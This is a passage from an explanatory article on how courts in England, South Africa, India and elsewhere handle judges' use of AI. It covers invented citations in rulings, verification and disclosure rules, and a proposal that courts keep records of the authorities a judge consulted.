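| Pooja Ramesh Singh, India | Six false precedents from the tribunal's own research | Both tribunals' rulings set aside; new decision required | No disciplinary order |
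| ARIHQ, Quebec | Invented authorities on the decisive point | Award annulled | New arbitrator |
| Phillips, Nevada | An allegation that AI made the whole decision | None | Immune from the lawsuit |

### Written guidance: verification, records and disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI and incoming Master of the Rolls in England and Wales, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It guides the senior judges and officials who choose, test and introduce AI tools, and supplements the October 2025 guidance for individual judges. Under that earlier guidance, judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name and must not enter confidential information into public AI systems, as Opperman notes.

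Under the statement, AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case, and a judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" anything AI has produced before using it, according to Legal Cheek. A steering group oversees which tools the courts develop, test and deploy, and handles concerns about them.

The word "verified" would cover the errors in FJL, because a judge cannot verify a reference to Lubbe without looking for the case. It is less clear whether the word covers omissions from a summary. Virginia's rules for generative AI address omissions by requiring users to check that the content is complete.

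Birss's own experience suggests that verification is easy when the judge already knows the law. In 2023 he had ChatGPT summarise an area of law and used the text in a judgment. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. A judge in that position can check a paragraph in a minute, but the software then saves only the time it would have taken to write it. When a judge uses AI because the law is unfamiliar, checking the answer may take nearly as long as finding it.

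A judge cannot safely check a citation by asking another chatbot. In Mavundla, a 2025 case, a South African judge who suspected that lawyers had cited invented cases typed one of the references into ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answer, that the case existed and was relevant, was wrong on both points (ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*). Newer models may do better, but the judge still needs to see the original judgment. The Labour Court said in October that an arbitrator who uses AI for research must confirm that the judgment exists and then read it.

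South Africa has no national rules yet for judges' use of AI. Opperman records that the Johannesburg court warns new acting judges not to rely on AI for citations or case summaries, and invites them to consider the English guidance and UNESCO's guidelines for courts. If AI did cause the errors in the March judgment, the warning either did not reach the acting judge or did not prevent the errors.

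South African judges resolved in July 2026 to finish a policy that will list permitted and prohibited uses of AI, but it was still a draft in October. They plan to start with what they call efficiency tools, including transcription, translation and document summaries. The Home Office's experience with asylum interviews is a reason to treat summaries with more care than the other tools.

In July 2026, India's Supreme Court noted that officials there were also still deliberating on rules for AI. The judges wanted a human in the loop "at every stage" and said that court orders alone could not settle how to use AI. They directed the body that regulates Indian lawyers to set up a committee on false citations and propose disciplinary measures. They did not set up an equivalent committee for judges, although the false precedents in that case came from a tribunal.

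English proposals on disclosing AI use have a similar gap, since they do not cover judges. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses certify that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements, and that expert witnesses declare any such use. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) explains that the Council's terms of reference excluded judges.

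Disclosing all of a judge's drafts would go too far, because judges need to test and abandon ideas in private. For most disputes, it would be enough for the court to keep a list of the authorities and main documents the judge opened, along with any AI text that went into the ruling. The court could release this record only to an appeal court or disciplinary body that had been shown a specific error. In the Johannesburg case, such a record could have shown whether the acting judge had opened the real cases he misquoted, and where Lubbe came from. It would also protect a judge who had read everything but copied a reference wrongly.
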